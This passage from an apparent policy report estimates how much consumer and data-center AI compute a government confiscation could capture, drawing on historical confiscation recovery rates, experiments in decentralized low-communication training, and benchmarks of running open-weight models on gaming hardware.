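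People returned much of the gold coin before the order. In early March the Federal Reserve had asked banks for the names of customers who had recently withdrawn gold and not returned it, and newspapers reported that it might publish the list. People lined up to bring the gold back. The threat worked because banks knew who had withdrawn gold, and it would have had less effect on a family that had kept coins at home for twenty years. Those who disobeyed the order made a paper gain when the government raised the price of gold to $35 an ounce in January 1934.

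### Radio sets in the occupied Netherlands

In May 1943, after a wave of strikes, the German occupiers ordered the Dutch to hand in their radios to stop them listening to the BBC and the exiled government's Radio Oranje. Owners received no payment, and anyone who kept a radio risked imprisonment. Members of the Dutch Nazi party could keep theirs. Collection took weeks to a few months, town by town.

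There were roughly a million radio sets. That total is fairly reliable because listeners had been paying a compulsory fee since 1941, which also gave the occupiers a list of addresses. The number surrendered is less certain. Postwar accounts suggest that most people obeyed, and 70 to 80% is a reasonable guess, but the figures are too round to rely on heavily.

The count also makes the campaign look more successful than it was. Many people handed in an old or broken radio and hid the good one, and others built simple receivers from spare parts. A family with a hidden set could pass the news on to its neighbors, so the occupiers did not stop the broadcasts from reaching the public.

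### Recovery rates

| Case | Estimated total | Surrendered or removed | Recovery rate | Time | Confidence in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining in China, 2021 | About 70 EH/s | 30 to 40 EH/s, mostly switched off or sent abroad | 40 to 55% | About 8 months | Low, because miners hide their location |
| Banned guns in Australia, 1996–97 | 1.1 to 1.6 million, if a third to a half of all guns | 640,000 | 40 to 60% | 12 months | Low, because several states had no full register |
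| Banned guns in New Zealand, 2019 | 61,000 to 240,000 | 61,000 | 25 to 100% | About 6 months | Very low |
| Gold coin in the United States, 1933 | $570 million | $283 million | 50% or more | 11 months | Moderate, because the records include lost coins |
| Radio sets in the Netherlands, 1943 | About 1 million | 700,000 to 800,000 | 70 to 80% | Weeks to a few months | Fairly high for the total, low for the number surrendered |

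The rate for China compares January 2022 with the months before the ban. The lower end is based on the change in hashrate, and the upper end is based on the change in China's share. The rate counts machines that left the country as removed, so it overstates how well the ban worked.

A plausible middle estimate for all five cases is that about half the goods were collected, far above the 2% that the invented example implied for consumer devices. None of the five clearly ended below a quarter. An order backed by a payment or a believable threat can apparently bring in a great deal without a house-to-house search.

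The cases are not a random sample, though. They are well-known campaigns by governments that could enforce orders across their territory, and two followed massacres that turned public opinion against the banned guns. There are also fewer good statistics on orders that people widely ignored.

### Applying the rates to gaming computers

Of these goods, cryptocurrency mining hardware is the most similar to AI hardware, but a gaming computer running a language model would be much harder to find than a mine. Miners have to stay connected to a pool to earn anything, and their machines run day and night. A language model on a home computer needs no internet connection and little power, so the methods Jiangsu used on home miners would find almost nobody running one.

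Radio sets were more like consumer computing hardware. They were ordinary household objects with innocent uses, drew little power, and sent out no signal that revealed the listener. Most Dutch owners still seem to have given theirs up, but the German occupiers had a list of households and were known to shoot people for resistance. A government without such a list or such a threat should expect fewer people to comply.

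People are more reluctant to give up goods that they use lawfully. An Australian farmer who gave up a semi-automatic rifle could use the payment to buy a legal bolt-action one, and an American who gave up gold coins got the same sum in paper money. Someone may also use a gaming computer for work or school and store photographs on it. A government could partly reduce this reluctance by taking only the graphics card, where it is removable, and paying for a weaker one. Buying the cards from 20 million American gaming computers at $1,000 each would cost $20 billion, a small fraction of what it would cost to buy the country's data-center chips. Macs have no removable graphics card, so the government would have to take the whole machine.

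On the other hand, most owners of gaming computers have no interest in running AI models and would gain little by breaking the law. Some Bitcoin miners complied even though they lost income every day their machines were off. So the rate for gaming computers could be higher or lower than for mining. For a government that acts on its own territory, offers payment, imposes penalties and has a year or two, 30 to 70% seems a fair guess. Better surveillance than any of these governments had might raise it, but nobody knows by how much.

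The remaining owners would be much harder to deal with. If people handed in 60% of the 20 million computers, 8 million would be left, and police who searched 10,000 homes a day would need more than two years to visit them all. Their lists would be incomplete, and some homes would have only an old card that someone had forgotten to hand in. People who kept their cards on purpose would tend to be those who most wanted to use them, and they would keep the best ones, as the Dutch did with their radios.

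A consolidator may not need to go that far. American gaming computers and workstations have the nameplate compute of about 4.2 million H100s. If a campaign collected 30 to 70% of that, between 1.3 and 2.9 million H100-equivalents would stay in private hands, equal to about 4 to 10% of the compute in the country's data centers in September 2026. A government that already controlled those data centers could decide that the remainder was too small to justify searching millions of homes. It might do better to stop the sale of new graphics cards and wait for the old ones to wear out. Australia still allowed imports of some types of gun, and the gun policy researcher Philip Alpers has estimated that these brought the national total back to its 1996 level within about two decades.

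## Experiments in training models on scattered machines

The gaming computers left in private hands after a confiscation might have the combined rated speed of one to three million H100s, but that would not be enough by itself to let their owners train a new model together. Chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly. Data-center links carry hundreds of gigabits per second, thousands of times more than a home connection. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to train with far less communication, and several start-ups have used these methods to train models of up to 72 billion parameters over the internet. Most of these training runs used data-center chips.

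### Why chips have to keep exchanging data

A language model learns in small steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, and calculate a gradient, which gives the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. The simplest way to share this work is to give every machine a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The machines then average their gradients before the next step, so the copies stay identical. A gradient contains as many numbers as the model has parameters, and a large training run can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

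Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this means for a home connection, which typically uploads about 60 megabits per second. Suppose each exchange may take ten minutes:

- 60 million bits per second × 600 seconds = 36 billion bits
- 36 billion ÷ 2, because data travel both up and down = 18 billion bits
- 18 billion ÷ 32 bits per number = about 560 million numbers

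So the model could have roughly 600 million parameters, very small by current standards. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, one exchange would take about eight days. At one exchange per step, DeepSeek-V3's roughly 235,000 training steps would take some 5,000 years. Even at the ten-minute limit, that many exchanges would take four and a half years.

### How low-communication training works

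The best-known solution is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Participants train separately for a while and only then compare results. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. All participants start with the same copy of the model, and each has its own share of the training text.
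2. Each participant trains alone for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The differences record how far its own training moved the model.
4. The participants exchange these differences and average them.
5. They apply the average to the copy they all started from, add some momentum from earlier rounds, and begin again with the result.

If a parameter starts at 2.00 and three participants finish their local steps with 1.90, 1.94 and 1.80, the differences are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.20. Their average is 0.12, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 1.88. If earlier rounds had also lowered it, momentum would lower it a little further. The DeepMind researchers found that momentum produces much better models than plain averaging.

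With 500 local steps between exchanges, the participants send 500 times less data, and quality fell only slightly in the original experiments. But each exchange is still as large as before, so the connection sits idle for a long time and then has to carry everything at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues.

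Participants can also compress what they send. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model, participants sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), participants sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant kept a record of what it left out and added it to later updates, so small changes that kept recurring were eventually sent.

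### The loss from adding participants

While participants train alone, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging the copies loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI cites 2025 measurements by Charles and colleagues, in which going from one participant to eight hurt the model as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 64 participants would need 2.25 times as much compute as a single cluster, and 10,000 would need about six times as much.

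The figure for 10,000 participants is very uncertain because it extrapolates to more than a thousand times as many as were measured. The direction of the effect is better established. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), results at equal compute get worse as the number of participants or local steps increases. With only a few participants, however, DiLoCo can beat ordinary training.

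A "participant" here means one full copy of the model, which can run on a single server or across an entire data center. A training run with few participants can therefore use a great many chips, which benefits hyperscalers more than volunteers.

### Runs on data-center chips

In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By the common rule of six operations per parameter for each token, that comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The run used up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. They trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates, so they were computing 82% of the time. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute. That suggests scattering the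 training did little harm to the model's capability.

Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from another start-up, Nous Research, shows that a model's size alone proves little about its ability. Lidin and colleagues tested a version from the first run on MMLU, which gives four possible answers to each question, and it scored 24.2%, no better than guessing. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the run mainly as proof that training at this size works over the internet.

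Covenant-72B is a much stronger result. Up to 20 participants at a time trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP in total. They trained alone for 20 minutes between exchanges, each of which took only 70 seconds. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Llama 2 70B, but Llama 2 did better on several other tests. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 after training it conventionally on nearly twice as much text. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the AI research newsletter Import AI, says people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

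Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips could join the Covenant-72B run. Eight B200s equal about 20 H100s, so every participant was above the draft treaty's 16-H100 threshold. The 20 participants together had about 400 H100-equivalents, which would fit in four shipping containers. A consolidator with good sales records would have a fair chance of finding servers like these.

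Some 2026 projects used larger models but trained them very little. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes how the company Macrocosmos split a 100-billion-parameter model across 48 older A100 chips in five American data centers. The run was about 65% as fast as one with all the chips in one place. It ended after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, having used about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/700 as much as Covenant-72B. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four internet-connected machines. Both are evidence that the software can handle models this large, but neither produced a competitive model.

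Google is developing the same methods for its own data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a comparison using Google's Gemma 4 models, the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks and conventional training averaged 64.4%. Google also combined two generations of chips in one run without harming the results. A consolidator that had seized many separate sites could use these methods to train one model across them, so better scattered training helps it as well as the people it is trying to exclude.

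### Splitting a model among consumer cards

With DiLoCo, each participant needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model and the data used to update it. That usually takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or about 130 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. The best gaming cards have 24 to 32 gigabytes.

The start-up Pluralis Research therefore splits the model itself. One machine runs the first few layers and passes its intermediate results to a machine with the next layers, and so on. Corrections then travel in the opposite direction. Without compression, each handover in an 8-billion-parameter model is about 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis designs the model so that the receiving machine can reconstruct the results from a hundredth of that data.

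In an early test, Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account of a later run, Pluralis-8B, which lasted 40 days in May and June 2026. The run processed 500 billion tokens and used 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, about half as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Outsiders contributed 330 machines in total, with about 60 connected at any one time. The run continued even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

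This is the best evidence that gaming cards can train a sizable model together, but the machines were not typical home computers. Pluralis required each machine to have 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than almost any gaming PC. Many of the machines were therefore probably rented servers with gaming or workstation cards. Nvidia's top gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, were in 55% of the machines, and another 22% had the L40S, a data-center card.

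The company also supplied much of the hardware. It ran the first and last parts of the model only on its own machines in a data center, and kept four more machines for each of the five parts in between. If all its machines had the same cards, outsiders provided about 44% of the pool's rated speed. The pool was equal to only about 40 H100s.

Avraham and colleagues compared the run with training in a single cluster, where errors were slightly lower. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable, scattered machines but not any additional harm from the compression. It also covers only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, because the single-cluster run stopped there.

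### Reinforcement learning

Developers now improve most models through reinforcement learning after the initial training. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Scattered machines can do much of this work because each attempt is independent of the others. A machine has to download an updated model occasionally, but it sends back only text.

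Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, starting from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The company coordinated more than 800 machines. Those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. Machines in such a system can generally work with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they don't have to wait for each update. Epoch AI does not say how many of INTELLECT-2's machines had consumer cards. It describes Prime Intellect's next and larger project, INTELLECT-3, as centralized.

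After a seizure, people with an open-weight model could use reinforcement learning to improve it without repeating the initial training. They would need machines that can run the model at a reasonable speed, and a smaller group of stronger machines to update it.

A contest can avoid communication during training altogether. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* describes one that ran from June to August 2026. Participants separately tried to improve the best version so far of an 8.6-billion-parameter model, and a challenger replaced it only after making measurably better predictions, which happened 203 times. The final model averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B. But the organizers did not prescribe or document the hardware, so the winning versions may have come from ordinary data centers. They also did not name the training data or say whether any of it contained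 benchmark questions.

| Run | Year | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100 data-center chips | About level with a small conventional model |
| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion | No total given | More than 800 machines of unspecified types | Reinforcement learning on an existing model |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 160 B200 data-center chips | Similar to Llama 2 70B from 2023 |
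| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 outside machines at a time, mostly with gaming or workstation cards, plus company machines | Slightly behind a single-cluster run |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 A100 data-center chips | Stopped after two days |

### Nameplate compute that training can use

Pluralis-8B used about 24% of the rated speed of its machines. Orion-100B reached 31% while it was training, but only about 25% after counting the pauses for exchanging updates. Lidin and colleagues do not give a percentage for Covenant-72B, but their batch sizes and timings imply about 22%. The three systems are quite different, but overall each used less than the 30 to 50% commonly assumed for a data center. In a direct comparison, Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens per unit of rated compute as a cluster of H100s training a model of similar size.

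Machines that take part lose perhaps a third of the useful compute they would have in a data center. For consumer hardware, the bigger loss comes from machines that can't take part, because most gaming cards have less than 24 gigabytes of memory and many homes have slow connections. If the computers that met Pluralis's requirements had 5 to 10% of the total rated speed of consumer hardware, and training used 24% of their rated speed, the usable share would be 1 to 2% of the total. That assumes every qualifying owner joins and leaves the machine on day and night.

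Better software may lower the requirements. Macrocosmos already runs a public training network for home machines, including Apple computers, but Cruz writes that it needs more work to reach acceptable speed and learning.

### The distance from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. According to figures in its *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the largest used about a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, which was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But the compute used in internet training had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in the biggest conventional runs had grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

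Epoch AI doubted that this would happen before 2030, mainly because the projects would struggle to attract enough hardware. The 2026 runs support that view. Another year of 20-fold growth would have meant a run of about 10^25 FLOP by now, but Covenant-72B, the largest of those described here, used a twentieth of that.

The largest data centers have kept growing. A hypothetical 100-day run on the 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, at 30% of their 16-bit speed, would perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, about 6,000 times as much as training Covenant-72B took.

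### What a large volunteer project could train

The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move. In 2020, during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 leading supercomputers combined. Epoch AI calculates what a network of that speed could do in 100 days:

*2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds = about 2 × 10^25 FLOP*

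That is comparable to the computation used to train GPT-4, but only if training used every available operation. At the 24% that Pluralis-8B achieved, the total falls to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, 100 times less than Grok 4's training used and about 600 times less than the possible run at Colossus 2 would use. If there were 10,000 full copies of the model and the sixfold penalty applied, the run would be equivalent to less than 10^24 FLOP of ordinary training.

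This may understate what volunteers could do today. Gaming cards have become much faster since 2020, especially at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Training methods have also improved, by about a factor of three per year according to estimates Scher and Thiergart cite. If those gains carry over to scattered machines, a network the size of Folding@home could probably train a better model than the original GPT-4. That model would still be far behind the best models of 2026.

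Matching a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 24% utilization would take about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or a third of the combined rated speed of all American gaming computers and workstations. If a confiscation left 1.3 to 2.9 million H100-equivalents in private hands, the run would need between half of the remaining hardware and slightly more than all of it. Nobody has organized volunteer computing on anything like this scale. Folding@home peaked at the equivalent of about 2,500 H100s.

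Epoch AI also considers Bitcoin, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware could pay for a site capable of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin grew to that size by paying its miners, and China's ban stopped much of the mining there within weeks. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what a legal, profitable network could become than of what could survive a seizure.

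### Training after a seizure

All these projects ran in the open, and no government tried to stop them. Pluralis published live figures on its machines and their locations. After a seizure, volunteers would need to find each other, trust the software and stay connected for weeks while the authorities looked for them.

The projects also depended on services that a government could shut down. Pluralis ran a central admission service that checked each machine's software and issued short-lived credentials. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through the storage service of Cloudflare, an American company. They were paid and coordinated through Bittensor, a blockchain network that Covenant AI later left. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI's founder accused a Bittensor co-founder of trying to take control of the project. A network described as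 decentralized may still depend on a few people whom a government can pressure or arrest.

Scattered training machines would be harder to hide than China's Bitcoin miners were, because they send far more data, and routing that data through another country would add delays that slow training. In the Pluralis run, the machines with the longest delays did about 40% less work than those with the shortest, though this was partly because they had weaker cards. A 450-watt card training around the clock would also raise an average American home's electricity use by about 40%. That increase, together with constant network traffic, would help investigators choose which homes to visit.

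A training run can survive losing some of its machines. When many contributors left the Pluralis-8B run at once, around step 40,000, the model's errors rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. In separate tests with a smaller model, learning slowed when fewer than about 85% of the expected participants completed an exchange, and recovered after the system removed the failing machines. But these disruptions were network faults and voluntary departures, whereas arrests might frighten away the remaining contributors, and informers could join the network.

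Fear would also reduce the number of volunteers. During the 40 days of Pluralis-8B, 612 internet addresses asked to join, and 208 got in. That is plenty for a run with 60 places, but a large project would need tens of thousands or more. Folding@home offered people a popular cause and no legal risk. Some people might join a forbidden project because they opposed the seizure, but there is no experiment from which to estimate how many.

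In simulations published in May 2026, Rahman found that models above legal compute thresholds can be trained on scattered machines at extra cost, and that chip registries and whistleblowers would help restore oversight.

Mid-sized clusters that a consolidator fails to find are therefore a bigger problem than gaming computers if it wants to stop rivals from training models. About 20 servers with eight chips each were enough to train Covenant-72B, and their owners would need to recruit only a few trusted partners. Several million H100-equivalents outside the largest fleets may include thousands of server groups that size, many of them abroad. A country beyond the consolidator's reach could put its chips in one building and avoid most of the losses from scattered training.

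## Measurements of what consumer devices can run

People whose gaming computers escape a confiscation could run AI models without training their own, because developers have published many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A single computer can run the smaller ones. How well it runs them depends mainly on how much memory it has and how fast its processor can read that memory.

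### Memory and speed

A model's parameters, also called weights, have to fit in the memory that the processor works from:

*Memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter*

Developers often use two bytes per parameter, but people who run models at home usually compress the weights to about four bits, or half a byte, each. Epoch AI assumes an average of 0.54 bytes, which allows for extra data that the compression needs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from August 2025, has about 20 billion parameters, so its weights take up 10.8 GB at 0.54 bytes each. At two bytes each, they would take up 40 GB, more memory than any gaming card has. On a 16 GB card, the memory left over after loading the compressed weights holds the software's working data and a cache of the text so far, which grows as the text gets longer.

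A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read all the weights that the token uses. This sets an upper limit on speed:

*Highest speed = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

In gpt-oss-20b, as in many recent models, most parameters are divided into groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Generating a token therefore requires reading only about 3.6 billion parameters, or 1.9 GB, from memory. Nvidia's RTX 5060 Ti, a gaming card with 16 GB of memory, can read 448 GB per second, according to GigaGPU's *RTX 5060 Ti 16GB Decode Benchmark*. At that speed, the card can generate at most about 230 tokens per second with this model. If every token used all 20 billion parameters, the limit would be 41 tokens per second.

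Real speeds are lower, partly because the card also has to read the cache. *Comparing LLMs performance on Ollama on 16GB VRAM GPU* (2026) reports 140 tokens per second for gpt-oss-20b on an RTX 4080, with 14 GB of memory in use. That card reads about 717 GB per second, so the model reached 38% of the theoretical limit. That speed is still many times faster than anyone can read. A newer model with 35 billion parameters, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also fits on a 16 GB card when compressed to about three bits per parameter. It ran at about 147 tokens per second in *16 GB VRAM LLM benchmarks with llama.cpp (speed and context)*.

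The strongest open-weight model is far too large for any of these cards. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). SemiAnalysis notes that its predecessor, Kimi K3, came in a 4-bit format, so 0.54 bytes per parameter is a fair assumption here too.

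| | gpt-oss-20b | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 20 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 3.6 billion | 104 billion |
| Memory for the weights | 10.8 GB | 1,512 GB |
| Data read per token | 1.9 GB | 56 GB |
| Highest speed at 448 GB per second | 230 tokens per second | 8 tokens per second, if the weights fit |

The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro alone would fill the memory of 48 RTX 5090 gaming cards. A user could instead keep the weights on a solid-state drive and read only those needed for each token. At a read speed of 10 GB per second, each token would take 5.6 seconds, and a thousand-word answer would take about two hours.

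Two servers with eight B200 data-center chips apiece have 3,072 GB of memory in total, which is more than enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. A small company with a modest cluster can therefore run the model, while hardly any household can. The difference matters because the model is close to the best closed ones on some tests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

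### Why a data center gets more from each chip

Reading the weights takes much longer than doing the arithmetic. Each parameter needs only two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. At 140 tokens per second, gpt-oss-20b therefore performs about a trillion operations per second:

*140 × 3.6 billion × 2 = about 1 trillion*

An RTX 4080 can perform roughly 400 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so a single user leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic idle.

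A data center can use that idle arithmetic capacity by batching requests from its many users. The chip reads some of the weights, applies them to every request in the batch, and then reads the next ones. An H100 can do about 600 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, while one request needs only about four operations per byte of compressed weights. In principle, the chip could serve about 160 requests at once before arithmetic became the limit. Models with experts need even larger batches to reach that limit, because different requests use different experts.

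In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured the energy a B200 chip used per answer from an 8-billion-parameter model. It fell from 6,449 joules when the chip handled one request at a time to 548 joules when it handled 64. The chip's power use rose from 255 to 883 watts. Together these figures imply that it answered about 40 times as many queries per second.

A home user can also batch requests by running several tasks at once. But each task needs its own cache, and a 16 GB card with 14 GB already in use has little room for more.

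### From rated speed to useful speed

These measurements roughly show how much the nameplate figures overstate what consumer hardware can do. NVIDIA reports up to 1.5 million tokens per second for OpenAI's gpt-oss models on a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If each chip is worth 2.5 H100s, that is about 8,300 tokens per second for each H100-equivalent. The RTX 4080 has about a fifth of an H100's rated speed, so its 140 tokens per second correspond to about 700 per H100-equivalent, a twelfth of the rack's rate.

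The NVIDIA figure is a vendor's best case. A real service might get 2,000 to 4,000, because it has to answer quickly and has quiet hours. If so, a home card with one user would do between a twelfth and a third as much work as its rated speed suggests.

Many consumer machines can't run a 20-billion-parameter model at a reasonable speed. Graphics cards with at least 16 GB of memory and Macs with at least 24 GB might account for 20 to 50% of the combined rated speed of consumer hardware, though this range is a guess. Multiplying the two discounts leaves 2 to 17% of the rated speed, with perhaps 6% as a middle value.

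If the world's consumer computers have a nameplate total of 20 million H100-equivalents, they would do as much inference as about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in a data center. Their share of the world's compute would be about a third by nameplate capacity but about 3% by inference. The 3% figure would drop below 1% with all the low assumptions and rise to about 14% with all the high ones. For a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the share is close to zero.

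### How often small models are good enough

The Stanford group that wanted to move AI work onto personal computers based its case partly on *Intelligence per Watt*, which several of its members co-wrote. The study tested small models on about a million queries, each with one message and one reply. Half were real messages to ChatGPT. Most of the others were reasoning questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics, and about 38,500 came from two standard tests.

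Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the queries through more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token. They checked the replies to the reasoning and test questions against known answers. For the chat messages, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether a small model's reply was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model.

For 88.7% of the queries, at least one of the 20-odd small models answered correctly. To match that figure, someone at home would have to store all the models and know which one to believe for each query. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, answered about 71% correctly, and it has 120 billion parameters, so it needs a machine like a Mac with 128 GB of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 67% over the four sets of questions, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three closed models from 2025, averaged 80%.

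The gap of 13 percentage points between a gaming card and a data center may be smaller than many people expect. Small models have also improved quickly, since the best one available in 2023 answered only 23% of the queries. Progress was much slower on the hardest reasoning questions. In a smaller set that Saad-Falcon and colleagues sorted by difficulty, no model could answer 134 of the questions at first, and the 2025 models still got only about 5% of them right.

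The study also found that a B200 gave at least 1.4 times as many correct answers per watt as Apple's M4 Max, a chip in high-end Macs, when both ran the same model one query at a time. This understates the data center's advantage, because a data center would batch its queries. With 64 queries at a time, the B200 gave roughly 30 times as many correct answers per joule.

Phones were much slower. An iPhone 16 Pro took 37 seconds per query with a 4-billion-parameter model that took 3.5 seconds on the Mac. The phone has only 8 GB of memory, which it reads at about a ninth of the Mac's rate. Phones could answer simple questions after a seizure, but they would add little capacity for longer work.

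### Long tasks

Single questions leave out much of what people now use AI for. The queries involved no follow-up messages, tools or images, and the researchers excluded very long ones. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results, so small differences in reliability at each step can become large differences in how many tasks it finishes. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such tasks, and one that does so 95% of the time will finish fewer than 1%. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the gap is usually smaller.

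A later version of the study includes a small test of agents on home hardware. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same models on an M4 Max Mac with 128 GB of memory and on a server with eight H100s. On each machine, they gave the models 80 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Mac | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, Terminal-Bench 2 | 37.5% | 39.7% |
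| gpt-oss-120b, Terminal-Bench 2 | 28.2% | 30.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, GAIA | 14.2% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, GAIA | 6.4% | 8.6% |

The Mac used compressed versions of the models and scored about two percentage points lower each time, which is within the margin of error for so few tasks. But the Mac took about 11 times as long. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the test a sanity check. It doesn't measure how far these models are behind the best closed ones, because both machines ran the same models.

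Only Qwen3-30B is small enough for a large gaming card, and it did worst. The better models need 128 GB of memory, which few home computers have. On this evidence, a typical surviving gaming computer could answer questions and do short tasks quite well, but it would often fail at long ones. The evidence is thin, though, and newer small models may do considerably better.

### How far consumer cards lag behind

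Epoch AI's latest estimate of the delay before the best performance reaches a single gaming card dates from August 2025. It compared the best closed models with open-weight models of up to 40 billion parameters, the most that fits on an RTX 5090 with 4-bit weights. The average lag depended on the measure:

- 6.3 months on an index of several benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis
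- 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning
- 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions
- 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies

Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The longer lag on LM Arena, which relies on users' own questions, fits that warning. None of the four measures tests long agent tasks.

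The size limit is also based on fairly short texts of about 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can generate 20,000 tokens before they answer, which increases the cache from about 6.6 to 15 gibibytes. An RTX 5090 could then fit a model of at most about 25 billion parameters, rather than 40 billion. Some newer models have much smaller caches, so the limit varies.

More recently, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, regardless of size, had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Models small enough for one card can't be ahead of the best open-weight models, so their lag is at least this long, and there is no sign that it has shrunk. Six months to a year still seems a reasonable estimate for these smaller models, provided that developers keep releasing new ones.

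### One model on several machines

Owners could try to get around the memory limit by splitting a large model among several machines, as Pluralis did for training. Running a finished model this way needs much less bandwidth than training it, since the machines exchange only a few tens of kilobytes for each token. Delay is a bigger problem than bandwidth, because each token has to pass through all the machines before the next one can start.

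If 48 homes with RTX 5090s shared Kimi K3.1 Pro and each handover took 30 milliseconds, the handovers alone would take 1.4 seconds per token. Each card would do less than a millisecond of work in that time. The group could fill the idle time with other users' requests, so it might run dozens of agents at once, but each would still be slow. It would also need spare memory for the agents' caches and would have to replace any machine that dropped out.

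The best-known real test is Petals, a volunteer system from 2022. Petals ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on 14 personal and university servers in Europe and North America, some with gaming cards. The model generated a little under one token per second, which is tolerable for a short chat but very slow for an agent that has to write tens of thousands of tokens.

Another approach sends a whole reply through the machines at once instead of one token at a time. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, used it to serve a 75.8-billion-parameter model over the internet from three servers, which had data-center chips rather than consumer ones. The approach needs a different kind of model, which nobody has yet trained to a competitive standard.

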